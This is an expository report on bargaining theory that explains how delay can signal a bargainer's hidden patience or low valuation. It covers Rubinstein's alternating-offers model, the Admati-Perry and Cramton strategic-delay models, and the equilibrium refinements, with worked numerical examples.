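# Delay as a signal of patience: bargaining when one side's cost of waiting is hidden

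## How patience divides the surplus when nothing is hidden

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that studies how parties divide a gain they can have only by agreeing. In bargaining, delay can signal patience. A bargainer who refuses offers loses something by waiting. If a patient bargainer loses less than an impatient one, the other side may take a long refusal as evidence of patience and improve its offer. Unions and employers, plaintiffs and defendants, and governments at war all lose something while they bargain, and often neither side knows how much the other is losing.

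The idea that delay can signal patience grew out of a result about bargainers who know everything about each other. Economists long doubted that theory could determine who gets what in a two-person bargain. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, recall that economists usually attributed the division to a vague "bargaining ability", and that even von Neumann and Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, left it to the players' psychology. In papers from 1950 and 1953, John Nash made the division depend on the players' attitudes to risk. Ariel Rubinstein then built a model in which it depends only on how patient each player is.

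### Offers in turn

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) models two parties, here A and B, who can share a surplus of size 1 if they agree on how to split it. The surplus is the extra value created by agreeing, such as the profit a plant earns when it runs and loses when its workers strike. A proposes a split, and B accepts or refuses. If B refuses, a round of length Δ passes and B proposes. They keep taking turns with no last round, and earlier offers bind neither party. If they never agree, both get nothing.

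Each party has a discount rate r, and a share received after a delay t is worth e^(-rt) times what it would be worth now. The discount factor for one round of length Δ is δ = e^(-rΔ). A patient party has a low r and a δ close to 1.

The rest of this report uses one example. A's discount rate is 10% a month. B's is either 20% (the impatient B) or 5% (the patient B). If the whole surplus came a month late, it would be worth about 0.90 to A, 0.82 to the impatient B and 0.95 to the patient B. For now, A knows which type B is.

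Short versions of the game show where bargaining power comes from. Osborne (2018), in *Microeconomic Theory II, module 1, Lecture 8*, starts with a single round in which A makes one offer and B can take it or get nothing, so A keeps everything. A second round, in which B makes the offer, gives B the advantage. B can refuse A's first offer and claim the whole surplus a round later, which is worth δ_B today, so A offers δ_B immediately and keeps 1 - δ_B. With a month between rounds, A keeps 18% against the impatient B and 5% against the patient one. With a third round, A makes the last offer, and A's share against the impatient B rises to 92%.

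These swings depend on who makes the last offer, which the rules set arbitrarily. They shrink as rounds are added, and Rubinstein's game removes them by having no last round. As Osborne points out, every point at which A is about to propose then looks exactly like the start of the game, and all the points at which B is about to propose look exactly like one another.

### Two indifference conditions

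That sameness lets us solve the game with two equations. Let x be the share A keeps whenever A proposes, and y the share B leaves to A whenever B proposes. A proposer offers no more than the other side needs to accept, so each offer leaves the other side indifferent between accepting now and refusing to propose a round later.

When A proposes, B gets 1 - x. By refusing, B would get 1 - y one round later. So:

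1 - x = δ_B (1 - y)

When B proposes, A gets y. By refusing, A would get x one round later. So:

y = δ_A x

Putting δ_A x in place of y in B's condition gives 1 - x = δ_B - δ_A δ_B x, and solving for x gives A's share as first proposer:

x = (1 - δ_B)/(1 - δ_A δ_B)

This is Rubinstein's formula. Some of A's share comes merely from going first, and that part fades as offers speed up. When Δ is tiny, 1 - δ_B is roughly r_B Δ and 1 - δ_A δ_B is roughly (r_A + r_B)Δ. The Δ cancels, and A's share tends to

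r_B/(r_A + r_B)

In the example that is 20/30, or 2/3, against the impatient B, and 5/15, or 1/3, against the patient B.

| A's share of the surplus | Impatient B (20%) | Patient B (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Offers a month apart, A goes first | 69.9% | 35.0% |
| Offers a month apart, B goes first | 63.3% | 31.7% |
| Offers a day apart, A goes first | 66.8% | 33.4% |
| Limit of rapid offers | 66.7% | 33.3% |

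In the limit, the split depends only on the ratio of the two rates. Rates of 1% and 2% a month give the same split as 10% and 20%, so two very patient parties can divide the surplus as unequally as two very impatient ones. If the other side's rate stays fixed, lowering a party's own rate always increases its share. Binmore and colleagues state as a general property of the model that it "always pays to be more patient".

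The equations show that this split is an equilibrium, but not whether it is the only one. There are a great many equilibria if each party's plan need only be a best reply to the other's (a Nash equilibrium). Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, takes any division and has both parties always propose it and always refuse less. Neither can then do better by changing its own plan alone. The problem is that a party may not want to carry out its threat to refuse. Suppose offers come a month apart, both parties expect an even split, and A offers the impatient B only 45%. B's plan is to refuse and collect 50% next month. But 50% next month is worth 41% to B today, so B would accept the 45% if A actually offered it.

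Rubinstein therefore requires the plans to be best replies at every point a player might reach, including points that the plans themselves would avoid. This is subgame-perfect equilibrium, and it rules out empty threats. Only one division meets this requirement, and Ray gives a short proof close to one by Avner Shaked and John Sutton. Let m be the least A can get in any such equilibrium when A goes first, and M the most B can get in any when B goes first. A's opening offer never has to give B more than δ_B M, because B can get at most M a round later. So m is at least 1 - δ_B M. When B goes first, B must leave A at least δ_A m, since A could refuse and get at least m a round later. (B gains nothing by making an offer that A will refuse, because that only delays B's best case.) So M is at most 1 - δ_A m. Together these bounds imply that m is at least (1 - δ_B)/(1 - δ_A δ_B). The same argument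 with best and worst exchanged shows that A can get no more than this.

### Why nobody waits

In this equilibrium B accepts A's first offer, so neither side ever waits, even though each side's power comes entirely from its ability to wait. With monthly offers and an impatient B, A offers B 30.1% of the surplus and keeps 69.9%. If B refused, B would get 36.7% a month later, which is worth 30.1% today, so B gains nothing by refusing. A would get 63.3% a month later, which is worth only 57.3% today. A would therefore lose about an eighth of the surplus if B refused, and avoids that loss by offering B exactly what refusing is worth to B.

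Both parties can thus calculate the cost of delay beforehand. The first offer already reflects each side's ability to wait, so neither side would gain anything by waiting or learn anything from a refusal, since both rates are known.

This result can hold even when people do not discount at a constant rate, but it can fail under some preferences. Many people show present bias, meaning they mind a delay starting today more than an equal delay starting later. Schweighofer‐Kodritsch (2018), in *Time Preferences and Bargaining*, proves that a weak form of present bias is enough for a unique equilibrium with immediate agreement. He also shows that certain preferences that violate this condition allow equilibria in which the parties agree late, after gradually rising offers, even though neither side hides anything.

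Rubinstein also considered parties who lose a fixed amount per round, whatever their share. If A goes first and has the lower cost, A takes the entire surplus. If A has the higher cost, A gets only an amount equal to B's cost. A tiny difference between the two costs therefore decides nearly the whole split, which is hard to believe of real negotiations. When the costs are exactly equal there are many equilibria, and Binmore and colleagues note that in some of them the parties refuse offers and delay agreement, even with full information.

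They also note that if the parties can divide a dollar only into whole cents, and both have the same discount factor above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium. Discount factors this high are plausible, since A's rate of 10% a month gives a δ_A of 0.997 when offers are daily. They reply that this is a problem only if people perceive tiny differences in time more finely than tiny differences in money, and they judge that the reverse is usually true. That seems reasonable, but it is a judgment about people that the mathematics does not settle.

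Patience also matters less when talks might collapse. Binmore and colleagues add a steady risk of collapse and show that each side's bargaining power becomes 1/(λ + r), where λ is the rate of collapse. Suppose that talks in the example collapse at a rate of 10% a month and leave both parties with nothing. With rapid offers, A's share falls from 67% to 60% against the impatient B and rises from 33% to 43% against the patient B. A higher risk of collapse brings the split closer to even, so each side gains less from being patient or seeming patient.

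### When A does not know which B it faces

Now suppose A does not know B's rate. A would like to ask an impatient B for 2/3 of the surplus and a patient B for 1/3. Being treated as patient doubles B's share from 1/3 to 2/3, so an impatient B would also claim to be patient, and A cannot rely on what B says. If A always asks for 1/3, A gives up a third of the surplus whenever B is impatient. If A asks for 2/3, a patient B may refuse, and both lose time.

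Game theorists call each possible version of a bargainer a *type*, distinguished by what it privately knows about itself. The B with a 20% rate and the B with a 5% rate are two types of the same party, and A bargains as though chance had picked one of them before the talks began. The probability A initially assigns to B being patient is the *prior*, written β_2. If half of the firms like B that A has met were patient, A might start with β_2 = 1/2.

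As bargaining proceeds, A updates the probability that B is patient using *Bayes' rule*, which weighs each type by how likely it was to act as B just did. Suppose A starts at 50% and asks for 2/3, which a patient B always refuses and an impatient B refuses 40% of the time. After a refusal, the probability that B is patient is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or about 71%. If both types were equally likely to refuse, the probability would stay at 50%.

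What B does thus depends on what A will infer from it, and A's inferences depend on what each type of B would do. A *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* is a set of strategies and beliefs in which every action is a best reply at the point where it occurs and beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. If A took any refusal, however brief, as proof of patience, an impatient B would turn down 1/3 today to collect 2/3 tomorrow. Refusals would then no longer separate the patient from the impatient, so A's belief would be wrong and could not be part of an equilibrium. A refusal can carry information only if an impatient B would lose too much by copying it, which may be the case when the wait is long enough.

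Bayes' rule doesn't apply if B does something that neither type was supposed to do, such as make an odd counter-offer, because it would mean dividing zero by zero. A may then believe nearly anything, and different beliefs can support very different bargains.

Much of the work on delay also relies on the *war of attrition*, a contest in which each side holds to its demand until one gives in and accepts the other's terms. If A and B each demand 2/3, each can either accept the remaining 1/3 on any given day or hold out in the hope that the other will give in first. Unlike Rubinstein's game, this one produces delay. Wolitzky (2024), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation*, points out that in the simplest version with mixed strategies, where each side gives in at random, the side that values the prize less oddly wins it more often. Each side has to give in just often enough to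 keep its opponent willing to wait, and an opponent who values the prize less will wait only if the other side gives in more often. This result disappears once each side might be facing someone who never gives in.

### The puzzle of delay

These tools seemed to make strikes and drawn-out lawsuits easy to explain. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, ask why parties go through a costly dispute when they could settle at once on the same terms. The natural answer is that they do not yet know what the terms should be. Each side has a reason to overstate its strength, so the parties may have to go through a costly dispute to make their claims credible.

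Hidden patience alone does not make delay inevitable. A theorem of Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite shows that some waste is unavoidable under any bargaining procedure when each side hides how much it values the good and neither is sure that a deal is worth making. Ausubel and colleagues note that the theorem does not cover parties who are unsure only about each other's discount factors. If A and both types of B had to take an even split or nothing, all of them would take it immediately, and nothing would be lost. Any delay therefore has to come from the way the parties bargain and from what they infer from each other's moves.

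Models of that process did not give a clear answer either, and *One-sided uncertainty and delay in reputational bargaining* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2015) describes how the literature fell short of its early hopes. Some models with hidden information had so many equilibria that they predicted almost anything. Others narrowed the field by restricting beliefs or strategies, but predicted practically no delay when offers could follow each other quickly. In 1989, Binmore and colleagues called an explanation of real-life delay "elusive", and suspected that doubts about whether an opponent is rational matter at least as much as doubts about his tastes. Abreu and colleagues did eventually obtain substantial delay from hidden patience, by slightly changing the rules of their model so that B could put off making a first demand without revealing that he was bluffing.

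## How waiting can prove patience

A cannot rely on what B says about its patience, but can learn more from how much B is willing to lose by waiting. When B holds out for a share s of the surplus, each month of waiting costs it roughly r × s, where r is B's discount rate. For a 2/3 share, the first month costs the impatient B about 12% of the surplus and the patient B about 3%.

That difference is the *sorting condition*, also called single crossing. The patient type must lose less by waiting than the impatient type, so that the patient type will wait longer for the same gain. On a graph of B's share against the length of the wait, each type has a curve through all the combinations it finds equally good. The impatient B's curve climbs faster, because it needs a 22% larger share to make up for a month's wait, while the patient B needs only a 5% larger one, so the two curves can cross only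 once. Without that difference, both types would make the same choices, and A could learn nothing from a refusal.

### The shortest wait that separates the types

Suppose A opens by offering b_1, the 1/3 that B would get if A knew B was impatient. B can accept the offer, or refuse it, wait t months and then claim b_2, the 2/3 that B would get if A knew B was patient. Assume for now that A's offer doesn't change until B speaks again.

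In a *separating* equilibrium the types act differently and so reveal themselves. Here the impatient B would accept and the patient B would wait. (In a *pooling* equilibrium they act alike, and A learns nothing.) The impatient B accepts only if 1/3 now is worth at least as much to it as 2/3 after the wait:

b_1 ≥ b_2 e^(-r_1 t)

Solving for t gives the shortest wait that works:

t* = ln(b_2/b_1)/r_1

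In the example this is ln 2/0.20, or about 3.5 months. The patient B must also find the wait worthwhile, which requires b_2 e^(-r_2 t) to be at least b_1. Here that holds for any wait up to ln 2/0.05, or about 13.9 months.

| Wait before B gets 2/3 | Value to the impatient B | Value to the patient B | Value to A of the remaining 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 1 month | 54.6% | 63.4% | 30.2% |
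| 2 months | 44.7% | 60.3% | 27.3% |
| 3.5 months (t*) | 33.3% | 56.1% | 23.6% |
| 6 months | 20.1% | 49.4% | 18.3% |
| 13.9 months | 4.2% | 33.3% | 8.3% |

If a two-month wait were enough to prove patience, an impatient B would also wait, because it would get 44.7% of the surplus in present value instead of the 33.3% it could have at once. At 3.5 months it no longer gains by copying the patient B, and a longer wait would reduce both parties' payoffs without giving A any new information. The patient B therefore waits 3.5 months and gets 56% of the surplus in present value. A gets 24%, compared with the 33% it would have kept by conceding the same terms on the first day. The delay needed to show A that B is patient uses up about a fifth of the surplus.

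The impatient B's discount rate sets the length of the wait, although the impatient B never waits. The patient B's own rate matters only because it affects b_2. With the shares from Rubinstein's limit of rapid offers, the formula becomes

t* = ln[(r_A + r_1)/(r_A + r_2)]/r_1

If the patient B's rate were 15% a month instead of 5%, t* would fall to about 0.9 months, because an impatient B would gain much less by passing for patient. If all three original rates were a tenth as high, the wait would be ten times longer, nearly three years, but would use up the same fifth of the surplus. The length of a delay is thus a poor guide to how much surplus it uses up unless one knows roughly how fast the parties discount.

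A's prior doesn't appear in the formula, so a patient B has to wait the same 3.5 months whether A puts the chance that B is patient at 5% or at 70%. The wait has to deter an impatient B from copying it, and what an impatient B would gain by copying doesn't depend on how common impatient Bs are.

### A's opening offer

The prior does affect what A offers first. A can offer 2/3 at once, which both types accept, and keep 1/3. Or A can offer 1/3. A then keeps 2/3 if B is impatient and ends up with the delayed third, worth 0.24, if B is patient. The low offer is better for A when

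(1 - β_2) × 0.667 + β_2 × 0.236 > 0.333

which holds when β_2, the prior that B is patient, is below about 77%. At even odds A expects 0.45 from the low offer and 0.33 from conceding.

A could also make an offer between 1/3 and 2/3. A better offer shortens the wait B needs to prove patience, since an impatient B gives up more by refusing it. But these offers beat both 1/3 and 2/3 only when the prior is between about 74% and 80%, and by no more than a third of 1% of the surplus.

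Delay therefore becomes more likely as A grows more confident that B is patient, until A is confident enough to concede at once. If A thinks there is a 10% chance that B is patient, the parties wait only one time in ten. At 70% they wait seven times in ten and lose about 14% of the surplus on average. At 85% A concedes on the first day, so an impatient B gets 2/3, the same share as a patient B.

### A silence that neither side can interrupt

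Waiting can prove that B is patient only if A cannot shorten the wait. So far A's offer has stayed fixed while B waits, but A has good reason to change it. An impatient B would accept 1/3, so once B refuses, A can tell that B is patient. A could then offer 2/3 the next morning, which would leave A with 0.33 instead of 0.24 and the patient B with 0.67 instead of 0.56. But an impatient B would then refuse 1/3 too, to get the better offer, and A would learn nothing from a refusal.

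Admati and Perry's *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (1987) builds this kind of silence into the rules of the game. A seller takes the role of A, and a buyer takes the role of B. Everyone knows the seller's value for the good, but only the buyer knows whether the buyer's value is high or low. They make offers in turn, as in Rubinstein's game, except that whoever receives an offer chooses how long to take before answering it, subject to a minimum time. According to Ausubel and colleagues, a player who refuses an offer commits to closing off all communication for a period they choose, and can neither make nor receive an offer until it ends.

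Suppose the good is worth nothing to the seller and either 100 or 40 to the buyer, and both sides discount at 10% a month. If the seller knew the buyer's value and offers could follow each other quickly, they would split the gain evenly, at a price of 50 if his value were 100 and 20 if it were 40. When she doesn't know his value but thinks it is likely enough to be high, she asks for 50. The high-value buyer accepts at once and gains 50. The low-value buyer refuses, stays silent for a time T, and then offers 20, which the seller accepts because the silence has convinced her that his value is low.

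The low-value buyer picks a wait of T months, just long enough that a high-value buyer would be no better off copying him. By copying, the high-value buyer would pay 20 and gain 80, but only after the wait, so 80 × e^(-0.1T) must equal the 50 he would gain by not copying. This makes T about 4.7 months. With that wait, the low-value buyer's gain of 20 and the seller's price of 20 are each worth 12.5 at the start.

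The buyer controls the length of the delay because he is the one who needs to prove his patience. If the seller could make an offer during the delay, she would offer 20 as soon as he refused 50, for the reason given above, and high-value buyers would start refusing too. If turns came at fixed intervals, the buyer could still refuse repeatedly, but the seller could improve her offer after each refusal.

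The buyer could also try to prove his patience with a low counter-offer instead of a long silence. *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* (Cramton, 1992), which extends Admati and Perry's model, repeats their objection that a weak bargainer can copy a strong one's prices, such as an offer of 20, more easily than its waiting.

How long the low-value buyer must wait depends on how the seller interprets silences of different lengths, as well as on the rules. Suppose she took any silence shorter than eight months as a sign of a high value. The low-value buyer would then wait eight months, since a gain of 20 after that delay is still worth 9 to him and he would otherwise gain nothing. She would never see evidence against her belief, because no buyer would end his silence after, say, five months.

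Admati and Perry exclude such outcomes by restricting what the seller may believe. Ausubel and colleagues compare the restriction to forward induction, which means reading a surprising move as the deliberate choice of someone who could gain by it. A high-value buyer who stayed silent for five months could gain at most 80 × e^(-0.5), or 48.5, less than the 50 he could have had on the first day. The seller must therefore conclude that a buyer who stays silent for five months has a low value. The same argument applies to any silence longer than 4.7 months, so the low-value buyer never needs to wait longer than that.

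Admati and Perry describe this as one intuitive restriction, while Cramton describes it as two weak assumptions and adds that the buyer's two possible values must be far enough apart. According to Ausubel and colleagues, the restriction selects the separating equilibrium only when the seller thinks the buyer is sufficiently likely to have a high value. When that probability is intermediate, there are several equilibria, and when it is low, the seller asks for the low-value buyer's price at the outset.

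Admati and Perry's main claim is that the delay does not vanish as the minimum time between offers becomes small. In the example, the low-value buyer stays silent for about 5.3 months if each side must take at least a month to answer, and for 4.7 months if the minimum is a day. Cutting the minimum to a minute makes practically no further difference. The delay persists because the buyer chooses how long to stay silent, and that length depends on what a high-value buyer would gain by copying him. The minimum time only shifts the prices slightly, by changing the advantage of going first. But when turns are fixed, faster offers mean shorter refusals, and under some further assumptions delay disappears (the Coasean outcome).

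This durability depends on the commitment to silence, which is hard to believe. Once the buyer chooses a silence of length T, he has revealed that his value is low. Ausubel and colleagues point out that both sides would then gain by settling immediately on the price they will reach anyway, and that the buyer knows this. Admati and Perry discuss the problem themselves. If the parties could resume communication any earlier, the separating equilibrium would collapse.

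Peter Cramton used the same rule in two papers and tried to justify it. In *Dynamic Bargaining with Transaction Costs* (1991), he suggests that a seller who improved her own offer before getting an answer would lose her reputation for toughness, and the buyer would wait for more concessions. He acknowledges that this defence is weak because reputation arguments can support a vast number of equilibria besides the separating one. He settles for calling the separating equilibrium a practical alternative to other models, to be tested against them with experiments and field data.

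Some real arrangements come close to an unbreakable silence. A delegation may fly home until a fixed date, or a union may be unable to vote on a new offer before its next meeting. The rule looks doubtful where either side can call the other.

The freedom to time one's offers does not by itself cause delay. Perry and Reny's *A Non-cooperative Bargaining Model with Strategically Timed Offers* studies two players who know each other's preferences and can make offers whenever they wish, except that each must pause for a fixed time after making one. If they can react to each other's offers arbitrarily quickly, every subgame-perfect equilibrium is efficient and close to Rubinstein's. So a bargainer who can stay silent has a reason to do so only if they also have private information.

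### Patience or a small stake

In Admati and Perry's model, the seller does not know how much the good is worth to the buyer, but she does know how patient he is, because she knows that both possible types of buyer discount at the same 10% a month.

Waiting can still separate the two buyers because the one with more to gain loses more by waiting. A buyer with value v who expects to pay a price p gains v - p, and he loses about r × (v - p) for each month of delay, where r is his monthly discount rate. At a price of 20, the buyer with a value of 100 loses about 8 a month, and the buyer with a value of 40 loses about 2. Getting the price down from 50 to 20 saves each of them 30. The high-value buyer therefore settles sooner, as an impatient person would, although both buyers have the same r. Cramton proves this in general. The price increase a buyer will accept per unit of delay avoided is r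 times his gain, so it rises with his value.

In the example with hidden patience, a month's wait cost r × s, where everyone knew the share s and only B knew r. With hidden value, everyone knows r and only the buyer knows the gain. Someone who watches a bargainer refuse and wait sees the effect of the rate multiplied by the gain. At a price of 20, a buyer with a value of 40 and a rate of 10% a month loses 2 a month by waiting, and so does a buyer with a value of 100 and a rate of 2.5%. Their delays would look the same at first, but the seller would want to treat the two buyers very differently. If she insists on 50, she loses the sale to the first buyer, who will never pay more than 40, but the second could easily pay it.

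Delay alone can therefore show that a bargainer loses little by waiting compared with what he hopes to gain. To tell whether he is patient or has little at stake, the other side needs separate evidence, such as the price of similar goods or the interest he pays on loans. Cramton begins his 1992 paper with a news report from Panmunjom in 1969, where an American and a North Korean general sat facing each other in silence for four and a half hours, until the North Korean got up and left. A spectator could not have told whether either man was unusually patient or had little to gain by speaking.

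The explanation for a delay also affects how much the delay wastes. With hidden value, the buyers who wait are those with little to gain, so only the smaller deals are delayed. In the example, a deal worth 100 goes through at once, and one worth 40 goes through 4.7 months later. With hidden patience, the delayed deals are as large as the immediate ones.

Many economists prefer to model hidden value instead of hidden patience. Cramton's 1991 paper gives both traders the same discount rate, arguing in a footnote that if their rates differed, the trader with the lower rate could lend to the other, and both would want the loan to be arbitrarily large. In the running example, A discounts at 10% a month and the impatient B at 20%, so a loan at 15% would suit them both. If B could borrow freely at 10%, it would have no reason to give up a larger share to have money sooner. On this view, traders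 with access to efficient capital markets should differ little in patience, so they would have little to hide.

The objection is strongest when both sides are large firms with good credit. It is weaker when a striker cannot borrow against next year's wages, or when a party loses something other than money by waiting. Ausubel and colleagues leave hidden discount factors out of their survey for a different reason, which is that hidden patience alone does not make delay inevitable.

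In a 1985 model, Rubinstein hid the discount rate but kept the turns fixed. The silence in Admati and Perry's model would work equally well as a signal of hidden patience. Under their rules, the patient B of the running example would refuse 1/3, stay silent for 3.5 months and then propose 2/3, and A would accept. But their theorem is about hidden value, so it does not prove that people wait to show how patient they are.

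### Running costs and doubt on both sides

In all three of Cramton's models, the value of the deal is hidden, but the parties know each other's discount rates. In the earliest, *Bargaining with Incomplete Information: An Infinite-Horizon Model with Two-Sided Uncertainty* (Cramton, 1984), the seller makes all the offers, and neither side knows the other's value. A seller who places a low value on the good expects a large gain and is in a hurry, so she asks for a moderate price, from which the buyer can work out her value. A seller who values the good more asks for a higher price, which fewer buyers will accept. The seller cannot stay silent, so if her value is above some cutoff, she lets the round pass by asking for a price that no buyer would pay.

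When waiting is costly, sellers in this model reveal their values sooner, because a seller who exaggerates her value then loses more by doing so. Cramton also finds that bargainers with high delay costs do worse, but he warns that this depends on his assumption that every value within a range is equally likely. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole had already found cases, in a two-period game, in which a player gains from a higher cost of delay. The rule that patience always helps a bargainer is therefore less secure when values are hidden than it is in Rubinstein's game.

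The 1991 model adds a running cost, such as a negotiator's hourly fee, which each side pays while the talks last. Only the buyer's value is hidden. Earlier work had studied discounting and running costs separately, with opposite results. With discounting alone, neither side gives up while a gain from trade is still possible. In a 1986 model by Perry, which has only running costs, the side with the lower cost makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the two sides trade at once or never.

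When both costs apply, Cramton finds that the buyer's response depends on his value. If it is high, he accepts the seller's opening offer. If it is in a middle range, he refuses, stays silent long enough to prove his value, and makes a counter-offer that the seller accepts. If it is low, he leaves immediately, because his gain would not cover the cost of proving that his value is low. The take-it-or-leave-it outcome returns only when one side's running cost is much lower than the other's.

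In the example with values of 100 and 40, suppose each side also pays 3 a month while the talks last. Bluffing now costs a high-value buyer more, so the low-value buyer needs to stay silent for only 3.2 months instead of 4.7. He is still worse off, because his gain, valued at the start of the talks, falls from 12.5 to about 6. If the running cost rises above 10 a month each, he would rather leave, and the two sides lose a deal worth 40. So in Cramton's model, the buyers with the least to gain do not necessarily wait the longest, because many of them have already left.

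Cramton also notes that Admati and Perry's rules oddly prevent the seller from leaving, as well as from speaking, during the silence. If the buyer's running cost is much lower than hers, she might prefer to end the talks as soon as he refuses.

In the 1992 model, the buyer's value and the seller's value are both hidden, and each could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so there may be no deal worth making. Either side may make the first offer, and both start out silent. As time passes, each grows more pessimistic, since a partner with a lot to gain would have made an offer by now. Eventually the side with more to gain makes an offer, and the length of its delay reveals its value. The other side accepts at once if its own gain is large enough. Otherwise it stays silent until it has shown how little it gains, then makes a counter-offer that the first side accepts, so the talks never need more than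 two offers. If there is no gain to share, one side works this out from the other's silence and ends the talks.

The opening phase resembles a war of attrition. The wait before the counter-offer is simpler, and the result looks like the formula for t*. Say the seller has revealed her value s by making an offer, and call c the value of a buyer who would just accept that offer. When offers can follow each other quickly, a buyer with a lower value v waits for

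ln[(c - s)/(v - s)]/r

and then offers the price halfway between v and s. A buyer whose gain from trade is half that of the marginal buyer waits ln 2/r, which is 6.9 months at a rate of 10% a month.

Cramton illustrates the game with a seller whose value is 0.1 and a buyer whose value is 0.4. If all values are equally likely, his formulas imply that the seller first asks for 0.40. A buyer with a value of 0.7 would be just willing to accept. The buyer with a value of 0.4 would gain nothing at that price, so he stays silent for those 6.9 months and then offers 0.25, which the seller accepts.

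With two possible types, the seller can tell from a long enough silence which type the buyer is. Here she can infer his exact value from the length of his silence, and each further month lowers her estimate. To do this precisely, she must know r. If she thought r was 10% a month when it was really 5%, she would infer from a given silence that the buyer's gain was much smaller than it was.

The delay in this game is wasteful, but it lets small deals happen. If all values are equally likely, the trading rule that gives the parties the largest total gain lets them trade at once when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by more than 1/4, and otherwise makes them walk away for good. This rule makes people abandon some deals that they know would profit them both, whereas in Cramton's game they eventually make every worthwhile deal. Cramton calculates that the 43% of sellers who value the good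 at more than 0.57 do better with the delays than under this rule.

The outcome hardly depends on how fast offers can follow each other. Cramton reports that, with a discount rate of 10% a year and all values equally likely, switching between daily, hourly and minute-by-minute offers changes the players' payoffs by less than 0.1%. He also says that his equilibrium is one of a continuum, so a trader who waits may be following a different plan. The other side can interpret the wait correctly only if both have the same plan in mind.

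### Buying less and walking away

A strong buyer can also prove his strength by offering to buy only part of the good. Bac (2000), in *Signaling bargaining power*, allows both this and the delayed offers that Admati and Perry study, and finds that the better signal depends on what the parties are trading.

If the good is something the buyer uses up, such as a stock of fuel, the strong buyer offers to buy only part of it, as long as he would use it more slowly than the weak buyer. He may lose little or nothing by doing so. A buyer who planned to burn half the fuel this year and half the next loses little by taking half now, while one who wanted to burn it all this year would run short at once. This signal works well when the buyer's patience is hidden, since patient people tend to spread their consumption over time. If the good is durable, such as a machine, the buyer cannot use it up slowly,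 and Bac finds that the strong buyer then relies on delay alone when the discount factor is high.

Delay can also become less effective as a signal when the other side can trade elsewhere. In *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, Wickelgren (2009) models a seller who can end the talks and sell the good on the open market. He shows that, surprisingly, this option can make her worse off.

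With the numbers from Admati and Perry's game and no outside buyer, the low-value buyer refuses a price of 50, stays silent for 4.7 months and then pays 20, which is worth 12.5 to the seller on the day he refuses. Now suppose she can sell the good elsewhere for 15. If she took his refusal as proof of a low value, she would do so that same day. To keep her from selling elsewhere, he would have to come back within about 2.9 months. But a high-value buyer would also stay silent for 2.9 months to get the price down to 20, since that would be worth 60 to him, compared with the 50 he gains by accepting at once. The silence would no longer prove a low value. In Wickelgren's equilibrium, high-value buyers therefore do not always accept the seller's first offer, and she loses some of the quick sales she would have made without an outside buyer.

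## Fixed turns and the choice of beliefs

Admati and Perry hid the buyer's value and let him choose how long to delay. Rubinstein's *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information About Time Preferences* (1985) was the first full model in which A does not know how much B minds waiting. A and B take turns as in his 1982 game, and neither can choose how long to delay, because every refusal takes exactly one round. B can therefore show its patience only by refusing an offer and by what it proposes next.

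In the running example, with monthly offers and A going first, A would keep 69.9% if it knew B was impatient and 35.0% if it knew B was patient. In a round where B proposes, A's shares fall to 63.3% and 31.7%.

### One refusal, two readings

When neither type of B is supposed to refuse, B's behaviour depends on how A would interpret a refusal. Suppose A's prior that B is patient is 60%.

In one equilibrium, both sides expect A to ask for 55% and both types of B to accept the other 45%. If B refuses, A concludes that B is impatient and from then on accepts nothing below 63.3%. The most B can get by refusing is therefore 36.7% a month later, which is worth 30.0% today to the impatient B and 34.9% to the patient one. Both values are below 45%, so both types accept. Theorists call A's beliefs *optimistic* because A takes any unexpected move as a sign that B is impatient, which favors A.

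A has no reason to ask for more than 55% either. If it did, a refusal would not be surprising, and A would learn nothing bad about B from it. B could refuse, offer A 49.8% a month later, and expect A to accept, because A can do no better by waiting another month to ask for 55% again. The best such demand for A is 58.9%, which the impatient B would be just willing to accept and the patient B would refuse, giving A 50.6% on average.

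In another equilibrium, A takes an unexpected refusal as proof that B is patient. B can therefore turn down A's opening demand, offer A 31.7% a month later and keep 68.3%. The patient B values that share at 65.0% today and accepts nothing less, so A asks for only 35.0%, which both types accept. A could instead ask for 44.1%, which the impatient B would accept, but the patient B would refuse, and A would get 34.8% on average.

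The players, their rates and the prior are the same in both equilibria, yet A gets 55% in one and 35% in the other. Nobody refuses an offer in either equilibrium, so A never sees anything that could correct its beliefs. Optimistic beliefs alone can support any share for A from about 35% to about 65%.

With this many equilibria available, the parties can also delay agreement for no reason. Suppose both demand the whole surplus for two months and then settle on 45% for A and 55% for B. If A asks for less than the whole surplus before then, they switch to an equilibrium in which A gets 35%. If B offers A anything before then, they switch to one in which A gets 65%. A prefers to wait, because 45% in two months is worth 36.8% today, more than the 35% it would get by asking for less. The impatient B, moving a month later, also prefers to wait, because 55% after another month is worth 45.0% to it,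 while making A an offer would get it only about 41%. With daily offers, the parties could delay agreement this way for nearly two and a half months.

This delay carries no information, since both types behave identically throughout. An observer who concluded from it that B was patient would be wrong 40% of the time, as often as one who guessed so before the talks began.

### Rubinstein's conditions

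Rubinstein reduces the number of equilibria by restricting what A may believe. *Information Collection in Bargaining* (Li 2008) restates his conditions, the first two of which concern preferences. One is the sorting condition. The other is that an impatient B would rather wait a round and be taken for patient than propose at once and be known to be impatient. In the example, being taken for patient gives the impatient B 65.0% next month, which is worth 53.2% today, while being known to be impatient gives it 36.7% today. An impatient B therefore never wants to make an offer that reveals its impatience.

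The remaining conditions concern beliefs and offers:

- *The patient-only rule.* If B refuses an offer and proposes terms that would leave a patient B better off than the refused offer but an impatient B worse off, A becomes certain that B is patient.
- *The both-gain rule.* If B's counter-offer would leave both types better off than the refused offer, A may not become more confident that B is impatient. Li tightens this, so that A's belief does not change at all.
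- *No second thoughts.* Once A is certain of B's type, it stays certain.
- *No hopeless offers.* B never offers A less than A would get from a B it knew to be patient (here 31.7%).
- *Ties.* A accepts an offer when it expects to do no better by refusing.

Rubinstein calls an equilibrium that meets them a *bargaining sequential equilibrium*. (Sequential equilibrium is a close relative of perfect Bayesian equilibrium.)

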